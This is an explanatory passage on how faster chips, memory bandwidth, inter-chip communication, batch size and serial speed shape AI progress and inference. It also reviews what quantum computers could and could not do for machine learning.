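| 122% a year instead of 49% | 1.7 points a year | 2.6 points a year | 4.3 points a year |

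The tenfold gain adds about 10 points through faster research (the logarithm of 4.6 is 1.54, and 1.54 × 6.5 is about 10). That brings the total to 25 points, or about 21 months of progress at the present 14 points a year. The faster trend, 122% a year instead of 49%, adds 0.40 to the logarithmic growth of compute. Two thirds of that is 0.27, which adds about 1.7 points a year through research (0.27 × 6.5). The total gain of 4.3 points a year would make AI progress about 30% faster, though the part from research would take a few years to build up.

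Several of the assumptions could be wrong:

| Assumption changed | One-time tenfold gain | Chips improving 122% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 points | 4.3 points a year |
| Slope of 4 instead of 6.5 | 15 | 2.7 |
| Compute has half of research spending | 22 | 3.9 |
| Return to research of 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 |
| Return to research of 2 | 35 | 6.0 |
| Researchers and compute are strong complements (ρ = −1) | 21 | 4.3 at first, falling towards 2.6 |
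| Experiments must grow as fast as training runs | 15 | 2.6 |

If compute and researchers are strong complements, the one-time gain is only slightly smaller, but the lasting gain is much smaller. Compute would grow faster than the number of researchers every year, and each further increase would help less. To keep the benefit, companies would have to hire researchers faster too, or use AI systems to do their work.

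The slope of 6.5 again looks too high. It implies that fivefold growth in training compute and threefold growth in efficiency would add 17.6 points a year instead of 14. Lowering the slope to 5.2 removes the discrepancy. At that slope, the faster trend adds 3.4 points a year, making progress about 25% faster, and the one-time tenfold gain adds about 20 points.

This figure of 25% holds whatever the return to research, provided the slope is set to match the present pace. Better chips currently supply about a quarter of the logarithmic growth in both training compute (0.40 out of 1.61) and research effort (0.27 out of 1.10), so doubling their contribution speeds up both halves of AI progress by about a quarter. The chips' share would be smaller at a company whose spending grows very quickly. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according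 to Epoch AI. If its research compute grew in line with that budget and its staff grew 2.5-fold, better chips would supply only about a fifth of the growth in its research effort.

The calculation leaves out an effect that could make all the gains larger. A more capable AI is a better research assistant, so each improvement helps to produce the next. Engineers at Anthropic reported that an early-2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this over the 16 ECI points gained since early 2025 and get about 9% more research productivity per point. They think the engineers very probably overestimated the effect. If the fourfold figure were correct, every point gained from better chips would eventually lead to more than half a point of further progress through better methods, and that progress would lead to more. The 25 points from a tenfold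 gain would grow to nearly 60, or to about 35 if productivity had only doubled.

At about 15% per point, each point would lead to at least one more, and the progress from a one-time improvement in chips would no longer fade. Cunningham and colleagues think the current value is below that threshold but rising.

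## Which parts of a computer have to get faster

A chip that does ten times as much arithmetic per second may finish a job only slightly sooner, because it still has to wait for data from memory and from other chips. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl made an argument about partial improvements of this kind, which engineers now write as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

p is the share of the original running time that the improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, 60 for arithmetic and 40 for moving data. If arithmetic becomes ten times as fast, its 60 minutes shrink to 6 and the job takes 46 minutes, a speed-up of about 2.2 times. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would leave the 40 minutes of moving data, so the speed-up could never exceed 2.5 times.

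The law assumes that the parts run one after another. But AI chips often work on one piece of data while they fetch the next, so Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) treats the running time as whichever is longer, the arithmetic or the data movement. The job would then take 60 minutes before any speedup, and faster arithmetic would shorten it only to 40 minutes, the time needed to move the data. If the arithmetic took 40 minutes and the data movement 60, faster arithmetic would save no time.

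### Why memory limits how fast a model writes

A language model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In the second, called decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before. The weights are usually too large for the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic circuits, so the chip has to fetch them from its main memory again for every new token. Each fetch serves only one token when decoding for a single user, compared with thousands during prefill.

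The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026). If each weight takes up 4 bits, or half a byte, a chip must read 24.5 gigabytes per token. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip reads 15.4 terabytes per second, so one user gets at most about 630 tokens per second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Reading the weights takes about 1,600 microseconds per token, while the arithmetic would take only about 7 microseconds at the chip's peak 4-bit speed, so the arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time.

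Developers have several ways around this limit. They can split the weights across several chips, which read their shares at the same time but then have to exchange results for every token. They can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that the best current versions of speculative decoding make decoding about three times as fast.

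The most important method is to serve many users together, so that each fetch of the weights produces a token for all of them. Epoch AI calculated the effect for Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and receives an answer of 1,000. If everything ran at its rated speed, the time in milliseconds to serve B users would be

time = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

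The first term is the time spent on arithmetic, and the second is the time spent moving data. Reading the weights a thousand times takes 869 milliseconds in total for all users, and each user's KV cache adds half a millisecond. The KV cache is a stored record of the conversation that saves the model from processing it again. The table below applies this formula to three numbers of users.

| Users served together | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Gain from doubling arithmetic speed | Gain from doubling memory bandwidth |
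|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 | None | 2-fold |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 | None | None |
| 2,000 | 330 | 667,000 | 1.6-fold | None |

With about 870 users, arithmetic and memory access take equal time, so speeding up only one of them achieves nothing. Longer prompts need much more arithmetic, and at 25,000 tokens the two are equal with only 130 users. A company that processes many long, new documents may therefore need faster arithmetic most, while one that wants fast answers for a few users needs more memory bandwidth.

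Real systems are slower. When Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, an earlier version of the model, the calculation fit best if chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, and if each token took a fixed extra 5 milliseconds. That delay covers communication between chips, starting each small program, and uneven division of the work. With 100 users, reading from memory would then take about 3 milliseconds per token, in addition to the 5-millisecond delay. By Amdahl's law, doubling the bandwidth would make each user's text appear only 23% faster, while removing the fixed delay would make it appear about 2.6 times as fast.

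Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips provide a cleaner test of memory's importance. The H200 has the same arithmetic circuits as the H100 but more and faster memory, so arithmetic cannot explain any gain in speed. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that the H200 delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on Llama 70B, one of Meta's models, though Wing is an investment firm and the figure is a best case.

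### How much work the world's chips can do for AI agents

Memory matters even more for AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps and use tools such as a program that runs code. An agent's conversation keeps growing, and most of each new request repeats what came before. In the DeepSeek runs that Quilici and colleagues analysed, half of all requests contained more than 88,000 tokens of input, but the median answer was 413 tokens. The system can reuse results from the KV cache for most of that input, which saves arithmetic but takes up memory.

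*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Jason Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimated how much agent work all the AI chips sold so far could do. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The agent work they could support per unit of arithmetic therefore grew 1.8-fold, an improvement that counting operations per second would have missed.

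Li described the Inference Performance Index, the measure behind this estimate, in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, and the Russian technology site iXBT explains it in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens already in the KV cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. It accounts for arithmetic, the size and bandwidth of memory, the links between chips, and support for shorter, less precise numbers. On this measure, a GB300 equals eight H200s, a far bigger advantage than it has in peak arithmetic. The two Blackwell generations, which include the GB200 and GB300, provided about 73% of all agent capacity in mid-2026 but only half of the peak arithmetic.

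The 4.6-fold growth has a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, but this covers only uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies have sold. The calculated index also ignores how well software uses each chip. When Epoch AI checked it with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the calculated throughput. The growth rate is still right if every chip falls short by the same factor, but real capacity grew less than 4.6-fold if software gets a smaller share of the calculated throughput from new chips than from old ones, which is common soon after a product's release.

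The gap between agent capacity and arithmetic may also be temporary. According to iXBT, Epoch AI expects slower growth because the change from the H200 to the GB300 was unusually large. Nvidia's next chips, Vera Rubin, should bring a gain of about 2.2-fold per chip. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and its arithmetic 3.4-fold. If both trends continue, arithmetic will eventually become the limit again for a fixed model and length of conversation.

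Memory size also matters. Quilici and colleagues compared Nvidia's B200 with the B300, which has 50% more memory. The B300 system could hold conversations totalling about 43 million tokens, against 22 million for the B200, probably because the weights take up the same space on both, which leaves most of the extra memory free for conversations. With 384 agents running at once, the B300 system found 91% of the stored text it needed in its fastest memory. The B200 system found 73% with 196 agents and had to fetch much of the rest from slower memory.

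### Chips designed for running models

OpenAI developed Jalapeño with the chip company Broadcom specifically for inference. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), its peak 4-bit arithmetic speed is 13.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, compared with 15 × 10¹⁵ for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the GB300. OpenAI concentrated on moving data instead. The chip has 64 sections, each with its own share of memory, and a special network brings data to the arithmetic circuits when they need it.

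OpenAI says that Jalapeño's peak throughput per watt is about 1.5 to 1.9 times that of the GB200 and GB300, and that it also does better than both when each user needs a quick response. OpenAI made these measurements itself, but it used InferenceX, a public set of tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis. A Jalapeño draws 700 watts and a GB300 draws 1,400, so even with a 1.9-fold advantage per watt, a Jalapeño would produce slightly less total output than a GB300. A data centre that is short of electricity could still get more work from Jalapeños. How much more depends on the power used by the networks, ordinary processors and cooling, because the comparison counts only the power of the chip packages.

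OpenAI had to improve more than memory bandwidth. A group of 128 Jalapeños can in theory read a model with a trillion 4-bit weights more than 2,000 times per second, but Tom's Hardware notes that actual performance is far lower. OpenAI divides answering an agent's request into three kinds of work. Arithmetic speed limits how fast the chips process the prompt, delay limits how fast they draft tokens, and memory bandwidth limits how fast they check those drafts. The mix of work changes with the model and the length of the conversation, so OpenAI chose a balanced chip instead of a separate one for each task.

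Amazon's Trainium3SR system, available to a limited group of customers since 1 December 2026, processes prompts on an ordinary Trainium3 chip and writes answers on a new chip that relies on SRAM, a very fast on-chip memory. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* reports that Ergo, Amazon's programming model, produces just over 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the second chip. If these figures, which come from Amazon, are right, different memory made one model write about five times as fast. But SRAM takes up far more chip area per bit than ordinary memory, so large models need many such chips, and speed may increase much more than work per dollar.

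### Moving data between chips during training

Training needs less memory bandwidth per operation than decoding, because each fetch of the weights serves many more tokens. But the chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly. Developers can give each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different part of the text, and the groups must then combine the weight changes they calculate. Developers can also split the model across chips, which then pass intermediate results to each other in every layer. Large runs usually do both.

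Dividing a calculation among more chips makes it harder for them to communicate without slowing the calculation. Suppose each chip calculates one square block of a large matrix product. The amount of arithmetic is proportional to the block's area, but the amount of data the chip needs is proportional to the length of the block's sides. With four times as many chips, each does a quarter of the arithmetic but needs half as much data, so it has to receive twice as much data per operation.

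Jung (2025), in *Compute Can't Handle the Truth*, writes that communication between GPUs often takes up most of the running time in large systems. Jung works for Panmnesia, which develops memory and interconnect technology and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The share of time spent on communication varies widely with the model, the number of chips and the quality of the software.

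Making only the arithmetic faster increases the share of time that goes to communication. If a training step spends 80% of its time on arithmetic and 20% on communication that chips can't do at the same time as the arithmetic, making the arithmetic ten times as fast makes the whole step only 3.6 times as fast. The larger training runs this allows would add 5 to 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the slopes from earlier, compared with 9 to 15 points if the whole step were ten times as fast. Faster links between chips, including optical links, would recover some of the difference.

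### The critical batch size

Even with perfect communication between chips, developers could not make a training run arbitrarily short by adding more of them. In each training step, the chips process a batch of examples and then update the weights. The next step uses the updated weights, so it cannot begin until the previous one ends. More chips can process a larger batch in the same time, but larger batches reduce the number of steps needed only up to a point.

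Each example gives a slightly different estimate of how the weights should change. With a small batch, chance has a large effect on the average, and doubling the batch makes it much more accurate. With a large one, the average is already close to the best direction, and extra examples hardly alter it. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described this trade-off in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*:

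steps = S × (1 + K/B)

examples processed = E × (1 + B/K)

B is the batch size and K is the critical batch size. S is the smallest possible number of steps, and E is the smallest possible number of examples for the same final performance.

| Batch size | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Examples processed, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the critical size | 11 | 1.1 |
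| The critical size | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times the critical size | 1.1 | 11 |

Raising the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of steps by more than four fifths and takes less than twice as much compute. Making the batch ten times larger again cuts the remaining steps by less than half and takes 5.5 times as much compute. McCandlish and colleagues found that useful batch sizes ranged from tens of thousands of images for ImageNet to millions of observations for a program that learned to play the video game Dota 2. The critical size also grew during training as the models improved.

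The minimum number of steps sets a minimum training time. If a run needs a million steps, and the chips need at least one second per step to send a batch through every layer, calculate the changes and update the weights, training takes at least eleven and a half days. Adding chips cannot shorten this minimum, but using chips and links with shorter delays can.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates that, for a training run lasting three months, data movement would begin to lower utilization significantly above about 10²⁸ FLOP. Above about 10³¹ FLOP, the run would be impossible even at low utilization, because there would not be enough time for all the steps. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years and reaches 10³¹ a little over four years after that. Below 10²⁸ FLOP, developers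 can get most of the benefit of faster chips by buying more chips, but close to 10³¹ they need hardware that completes each step sooner.

These limits could change. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph noted that larger batches, or models with fewer but wider layers, would allow much larger runs. Later in 2024, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues trained language models with up to 1.2 billion weights and reported in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* that the critical batch size depends mainly on how much text a model trains on rather than on its size. If that also holds for much larger models, developers who train on more text can use larger batches and keep more chips busy, but a shortage of text would limit how many chips they could use at once.

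### One fast researcher or ten slower ones

Serial speed also matters for research if, as Sandberg suggested, insights have to come one after another. Suppose a project consists of ten problems that each take one researcher a month. If the problems are independent, ten researchers finish in a month, and so does one researcher who thinks ten times as fast. If each problem depends on the answer to the previous one, ten researchers still need ten months, while the fast one needs only one. If half the work has to be done in sequence and the rest can be done in parallel, ten researchers finish 1.8 times as fast as one by Amdahl's law, while the fast researcher still finishes ten times as fast.

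The fast researcher also loses no time to explaining ideas or dividing up work. Time lost in these ways is one reason why λ, the effect of extra effort on the rate of discovery in the economic model described earlier, may be below 1. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers, with ten times the compute for their experiments, make discoveries about three times as fast. If the researchers and everything they depend on ran ten times as fast instead, they would do ten years of research in one year, whatever the value of λ.

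Faster thinking does not make experiments finish sooner. If a researcher spends 40% of a project thinking and 60% waiting for results, thinking ten times as fast makes the project only about 1.6 times as fast. The researcher could work on other projects while waiting, which would produce more research but not shorten any single chain of experiments. Ten people also have more varied knowledge than one fast researcher, and one of them may see a mistake that the fast researcher keeps making. Ten copies of the same AI model would have less of this advantage.

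The same chips can run many AI researchers slowly or fewer of them faster. In Epoch AI's idealised rack, serving 100 copies instead of 870 makes each one write about 42% faster but cuts their total output by 84%. This would be worthwhile only for work with very long chains of dependent steps. Hardware with faster memory and shorter delays would speed up each copy without reducing the number of copies as much.

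### Agents and reinforcement learning on long tasks

An agent spends part of its time writing and part waiting for tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a test of how much total work a system can do and how fast each agent runs during realistic programming sessions. Nvidia explains that the test imitates the tools with delays, which have a median of one second and are the same for every system. A better AI chip therefore does not shorten these delays.

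Waiting for tools makes the gain from faster writing much smaller. At 400 tokens per second, an agent writes a median answer of 413 tokens in about one second and then waits another second for its tool. At 2,200 tokens per second, the speed Amazon claims for its new system, writing takes 0.2 seconds and the wait stays the same. The agent writes 5.5 times as fast, but the whole cycle is only 1.7 times as fast. If the tool takes a minute to test a large program, the gain is barely noticeable. Ordinary processors run most of these tools, so they may also have to get faster. Nvidia says the processor in its Vera Rubin system will speed up tool calls.

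Nvidia reports that on this test a GB300 system supports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as an H200 system when running DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is a vendor's best case at one required speed. It is far more than the eightfold gain per chip on Li's index, even though a GB300 draws more power, which reduces its gain per megawatt. Much of the gap is probably because an older chip that can barely meet the speed requirement can serve very few agents at once. A developer that can accept slower agents would gain less from the new system.

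An agent must also process whatever is new in its conversation before it writes anything, and the time this takes depends on the model as well as the chip. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports measurements from September 2026 in which the time before the first token grew with the square of the conversation's length for two versions of GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to it for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. At those rates, a conversation ten times as long would make the delay about 100 times as long for GPT-5.6 and about ten times as long for the Claude models. For very long tasks, changing the model or how a company runs it could therefore save more time than several generations of chips.

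Serial speed may matter most in reinforcement learning on long tasks. The model often has to finish an attempt before the training program can score it and adjust the weights for the next round. If an attempt takes a million tokens, writing it at 400 tokens per second takes about 42 minutes, so 1,000 rounds take 29 days. At 2,200 tokens per second they take just over 5 days. Time spent waiting for tools would add to both figures. Extra chips allow more attempts in each round, which helps up to the critical batch size, but they do not make a round shorter.

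Developers can avoid some of the waiting by starting new attempts before the slowest ones have finished. The model then learns partly from attempts made by an older version of itself, which are less useful for training if that version is too old. Longer tasks worsen this problem because the weights change more during each attempt. A developer that wants to train a model on tasks lasting days would therefore benefit from faster token generation and faster tools even if it already had more chips than it could use.

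## What quantum computers could do for machine learning

Quantum computers are far slower than ordinary chips at individual operations and will probably stay that way. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), which reports on a workshop of the US National Quantum Initiative, concludes that any quantum advantage must come from doing the same task in fewer operations. For a few problems, such as factoring large numbers, the reduction is enormous. Researchers have also proposed quantum methods for training neural networks, but these have to make up for the slow operations and the overhead of getting data in and out.

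### Qubits, superposition and interference

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the quantum equivalent, can be in a superposition of both, with a number called an amplitude for each. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1 and destroys the superposition. The square of each amplitude is the probability of that result, so amplitudes of 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1 give chances of 36% and 64%.

A group of n qubits has an amplitude for every possible string of n bits, so 50 qubits have about 10¹⁵ amplitudes. One operation can change all of them, but measuring the qubits gives only one string of 50 bits. A program that put all the possible answers into an equal superposition and then measured the qubits would do no better than guessing, even though people often say that a quantum computer tries every answer at once.

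Useful quantum algorithms rely on interference. Amplitudes can be negative, so different routes to the same result can cancel out. For example, one common operation turns 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1. Measuring the qubit at that point gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Applying the operation a second time before measuring always gives 0, because the two routes to 1 have amplitudes of +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, while the two routes to 0 add up to 1.

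In 1996 Lov Grover used interference to speed up search. Finding the one right answer among a million possibilities takes an ordinary computer about 500,000 tries on average. Grover's algorithm starts with the same small amplitude on every possibility and moves a little more onto the right one at each step. After about 785 steps, a measurement almost certainly gives the right answer. The number of steps grows with the square root of the number of possibilities, a quadratic speed-up. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm for factoring has an exponential advantage over the best known ordinary method because it exploits a repeating pattern in the arithmetic. Most problems have no known pattern of this kind, so a quantum computer is not a faster general-purpose machine.

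Small disturbances also cause errors in qubits. Engineers therefore plan to combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit so that errors can be detected and corrected. This takes extra hardware and makes every operation slower.

### The case for quantum AI

Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven (2026) predict in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* that quantum computing and AI will have merged by AI's centenary in the 2050s. Spiropulu is a physicist at the California Institute of Technology who co-founded a quantum-networking company, and Neven leads Google's quantum laboratory. They expect quantum computers to make training cheaper, supply new training data and speed up science in general.

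Their claim about training starts from a network with as many weights as training examples. If both numbers are n, one pass through the data takes about n² operations. For t passes, they compare

ordinary training: t × n²

quantum training: n + t × log n

The single n in the second line represents the work of loading the examples into quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would let a program look up many entries in superposition. With a trillion examples, an ordinary computer needs 10²⁴ operations per pass. The quantum computer needs about 10¹² steps to load the data and then about 40 per pass. Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that large-scale QRAM does not exist and that nobody knows how to make it fast and error-corrected at a reasonable cost.

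Proponents claim that quantum computers can simulate molecules and materials more accurately than ordinary computers, producing data that AI models can learn from. Chemists already train neural networks on calculated molecular energies, but those calculations are unreliable when electrons strongly affect one another. Quantum simulations could also provide data on the hot, dense plasma in a fusion experiment, which lasts for a tiny fraction of a second and is extremely expensive to produce. Better simulations could help researchers design drugs, fusion reactors and materials even if AI did not improve.

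Much of this case does not depend on proven speed-ups. Researchers found by trial and error that neural networks work well, and still can't fully explain why. Spiropulu and Neven argue that quantum versions of machine-learning methods also need testing on real problems, which will require larger machines. That is a good reason not to rule them out. But ordinary neural networks ran on the fastest computers available, whereas a quantum version has to work well enough to make up for very slow hardware.

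### Linear equations and the fine print

Many quantum methods for machine learning build on an algorithm that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009, usually called HHL. It deals with equations of the form Ax = b, where A is a table of known numbers, b is a list of known numbers and x is the list of unknowns. Fitting a line to data is a small problem of this type. Leaving out constant factors, the running time for N unknowns is

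log(N) × s² × κ² / ε

Here, s is the number of nonzero entries in each row of A, and ε is the permitted error. The condition number κ describes how strongly a small error in b can affect x. An ordinary computer needs time at least proportional to N just to write down the answers. For a trillion unknowns, log(N) is only about 40, so the speed-up is exponential if s, κ and 1/ε stay small.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, set out the conditions in a 2015 article, "Read the fine print". The computer must put b into a quantum state quickly and have fast access to A, which usually means that most of A's entries are zero or follow a simple rule. A's condition number must not grow much with N. Finally, the user must be content with limited information about x, because the algorithm stores its entries as amplitudes, which a measurement doesn't reveal directly. Recovering all N entries takes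 at least about N runs, which removes the exponential advantage.

Suppose there are a trillion unknowns, with 100 nonzero entries per row, a condition number of 1,000 and a permitted error of 1%. The formula gives 4 × 10¹³ steps, which would take nearly 13 years at 10 microseconds each. Newer versions of the algorithm depend much less on κ and ε and might need only a few million steps, which would take about a minute. But these counts assume that the quantum computer can already access the data. The table A has 100 trillion nonzero entries, and loading them as 16-bit numbers at a billion bits per second would take more than 18 days. An ordinary iterative method would need about 10¹⁸ operations. A cluster with the speed of one modern AI chip and enough memory for the table could do that arithmetic in about 17 minutes.

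### The cost of loading ordinary data

The loading speed in this example comes from *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023), which describes a quantum computer that might exist in a few decades, with 10,000 logical qubits and 10 microseconds per operation. If each bit of data takes only one operation to load, this computer could load a billion bits per second. A single graphics chip available in 2023 could load 10,000 times as many.

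At that speed, a text dataset of 15 trillion tokens, at 16 bits each, takes almost three days to load once. That would be acceptable for a training run lasting months, but without QRAM, an algorithm has to reload the data whenever it needs them. A thousand passes would take more than seven years. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that quantum computers suit problems with little data and a lot of calculation, whereas training a language model requires a lot of both.

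QRAM would avoid the repeated loading, but it needs ordinary processors to keep it running. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that these processors could often solve the original problem themselves.

Some speed-ups also disappeared when researchers gave ordinary computers equally convenient access to the data. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommendation systems, which predict what customers will like from past ratings. It appeared to be exponentially faster than any ordinary method. In 2018 Ewin Tang found an algorithm for ordinary computers that was only polynomially slower than the quantum one.

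Kerenidis and Prakash had assumed that the ratings were stored in a way that lets a computer quickly prepare a quantum state. Tang noticed that the same storage lets an ordinary computer pick ratings at random, with larger ones more likely. If customers' tastes follow a few common patterns, a modest random sample is enough to make recommendations. Researchers later used similar methods to remove exponential speed-ups from other quantum algorithms, including some for clustering and for simplifying large datasets. The polynomial factors can still be large, so Tang's result does not show that the ordinary algorithm is faster in practice. HHL can keep its exponential advantage when A has no simple overall pattern and Aaronson's conditions hold.

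### Training a neural network on a quantum computer

In *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026) calculated how long quantum training would take, including the time to load the data and read it out. They examined a method by Liu and colleagues that is meant to speed up the whole of training exponentially.

In ordinary training, the change in each weight depends on the other weights in a complicated, nonlinear way, which HHL can't handle directly. Liu and colleagues approximate the change with a polynomial and treat every product of weights as a new unknown. For a model with d weights and products of up to K of them, each training step has

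d + d² + … + dᴷ

unknowns. A billion weights and K = 3 give about 10²⁷. They then put all the training steps into one enormous set of linear equations. Because the running time of an HHL-type algorithm depends on the logarithm of the number of unknowns, even this many need not be a problem.

The method works only if errors shrink from one step to the next, the steps are small, and each weight's change depends on few other weights. It can also recover only the largest weights efficiently, and their number must not grow with the size of the model. Current language models have billions of weights that matter, although developers can often remove some without making the model much worse.

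Wolf and colleagues found that the full quantum method becomes faster than ordinary training only for models with more than 10²⁰ weights and computations lasting more than 10¹⁹ seconds. Those thresholds are about 60 million times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro and more than 20 times the age of the universe. They based the calculation on an older equation-solver because it was the only one with a published estimate of the resources it would need on an error-corrected machine. A newer solver should be faster, but even a computation a billion times shorter would last about 300 years.

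Another approach drops HHL and uses the quantum circuit itself as the model. The circuit has adjustable settings, like a neural network's weights, and an ordinary computer changes them to improve the measured output. This works on small machines but runs into barren plateaus, which Jarrod McClean and colleagues described in 2018. For many circuits, the effect of changing a setting shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits, so finding out which change would help takes an enormous number of repeated measurements. In a typical case with 50 qubits, measuring the effect of one setting would take about 10¹⁵ runs, or more than 30,000 years at a thousand runs per second.

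Researchers have designed circuits that avoid barren plateaus, but Marco Cerezo and colleagues reported in 2023 that many of these are easy for ordinary computers to simulate. Such circuits often avoid the problem by using only a small part of the space of possible quantum states, which an ordinary computer can keep track of. In some cases, the ordinary computer first needs measurements from a quantum device but can do the rest of the training alone. Cerezo and colleagues didn't prove this for every circuit, and a well-chosen starting point might make a hard-to-simulate circuit trainable. Still, a quantum model has to be both trainable and hard to simulate, and these requirements conflict in the best-understood cases.

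### The break-even time for a quadratic speed-up

Some problems need almost no data, such as searching for the best solution to a small set of equations. A quadratic speed-up could help there without QRAM, so only the speed of the hardware matters. If a quantum computer needs M steps and an ordinary one needs M², their running times are

quantum time = M × t_Q

ordinary time = M² × t_C

where t_Q and t_C are the times per step. The two are equal when M = t_Q / t_C. With 10 microseconds per quantum step and 10¹⁵ ordinary operations per second, M is 10¹⁰ and both computers take 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. For longer problems, the quantum computer wins. One that takes it 280 hours takes the ordinary chip 2,800.

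If an AI company divides the search among 100,000 chips, a quantum computer breaks even only after 10¹⁵ steps, which take about 320 years. To get back to 28 hours, the company would need to divide the search among 100,000 quantum computers. The example also favors the quantum computer by assuming that checking one possibility takes a single operation. If a check takes 1,000 operations on either machine, the break-even times are 1,000 times as long, or about three years against one chip.

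In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020), Babbush, McClean and colleagues made a similar calculation for a small error-corrected quantum computer. They estimated that one basic logical operation takes about 170 microseconds, while the equivalent operation on an ordinary chip takes less than a billionth of a second. One of their examples was simulated annealing, a method that improves a solution through many small random changes. For a problem with 512 variables, one step takes 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on one core of an ordinary processor. They also calculated break-even times for larger speed-ups, where an ordinary computer needs M³ or M⁴ steps to match M steps on a quantum computer, though such speed-ups are not expected for simulated annealing.

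| Speed-up | Simple example, 1 chip | Simple example, 100,000 chips | Annealing, 1 core | Annealing, a million times faster in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (M²) | 28 hours | 320 years | 320 days | 880,000 years |
| Cubic (M³) | 1 second | 5 minutes | 58 minutes | 40 days |
| Quartic (M⁴) | 0.02 seconds | 1 second | 3 minutes | 5 hours |

Neven, who now predicts that quantum computing and AI will merge, was one of Babbush's co-authors on the 2020 paper. His prediction is compatible with the paper, which casts doubt only on quadratic speed-ups on early machines and supports looking for larger speed-ups.

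Hoefler and colleagues calculated how much work a quantum computer could do each time it checks a possibility if the whole run can take at most about two weeks. With a quadratic speed-up, the limit is 0.2 multiplications of 16-bit numbers, so even one is too many. A cubic speed-up allows about 46,000, and a quartic one 2.8 million. They compared a much larger hypothetical machine with only one ordinary chip, yet reached almost the same conclusion as Babbush and colleagues. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) cites later studies of other search problems with similar findings.

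Faster quantum operations would help a great deal, because the break-even time falls with the square of their speed. Babbush and colleagues calculate that, for annealing compared with ordinary computing sped up a thousandfold by parallel processing, operations 10 times faster would cut the break-even time from 880 years to about 9, and operations 1,000 times faster would cut it to less than 8 hours. But ordinary chips are improving too. If a fixed budget buys 49% more ordinary computing each year, quantum operations must become 22% faster each year just to keep the break-even time the same.

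### Recent results with ordinary data

Zhao and colleagues report what is probably the strongest recent result for machine learning on ordinary data. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, avoids QRAM. The computer uses each example to rotate its quantum state slightly, then discards the example. The rotations build up a compressed description of the dataset, which the computer can use to sort examples into two classes or to find their most important pattern. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for datasets that meet certain conditions, a small quantum computer can do these tasks, while any ordinary computer needs exponentially more memory.

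In simulations of the method on film reviews and on measurements of gene activity in single cells, fewer than 60 logical qubits were enough to match ordinary methods that used 10,000 to a million times as much memory. But a million times 60 is only 60 million stored numbers, which take up about a quarter of a gigabyte, and an ordinary phone has more memory than that. The advantage would become useful only with far larger datasets.

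The method also doesn't save time if the ordinary computer has enough memory. The quantum computer still has to process every example, and Zhao and colleagues say ordinary computers may be faster in practice because each operation takes less time. Their results cover linear methods, which are much simpler than language models. The method would not currently speed up training for AI companies that already store their datasets in huge data centres. It might be useful for scientific instruments that produce more data than anyone can store.

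*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) adapted the method for existing quantum computers and tested it on matching DNA sequences. The adapted method needed relatively few samples, but its programs were too long for current machines to run. It also prepares the whole program in advance on an ordinary computer, so the proof of a memory advantage no longer applies. The original method needs a quantum computer that keeps its state intact while new data arrive.

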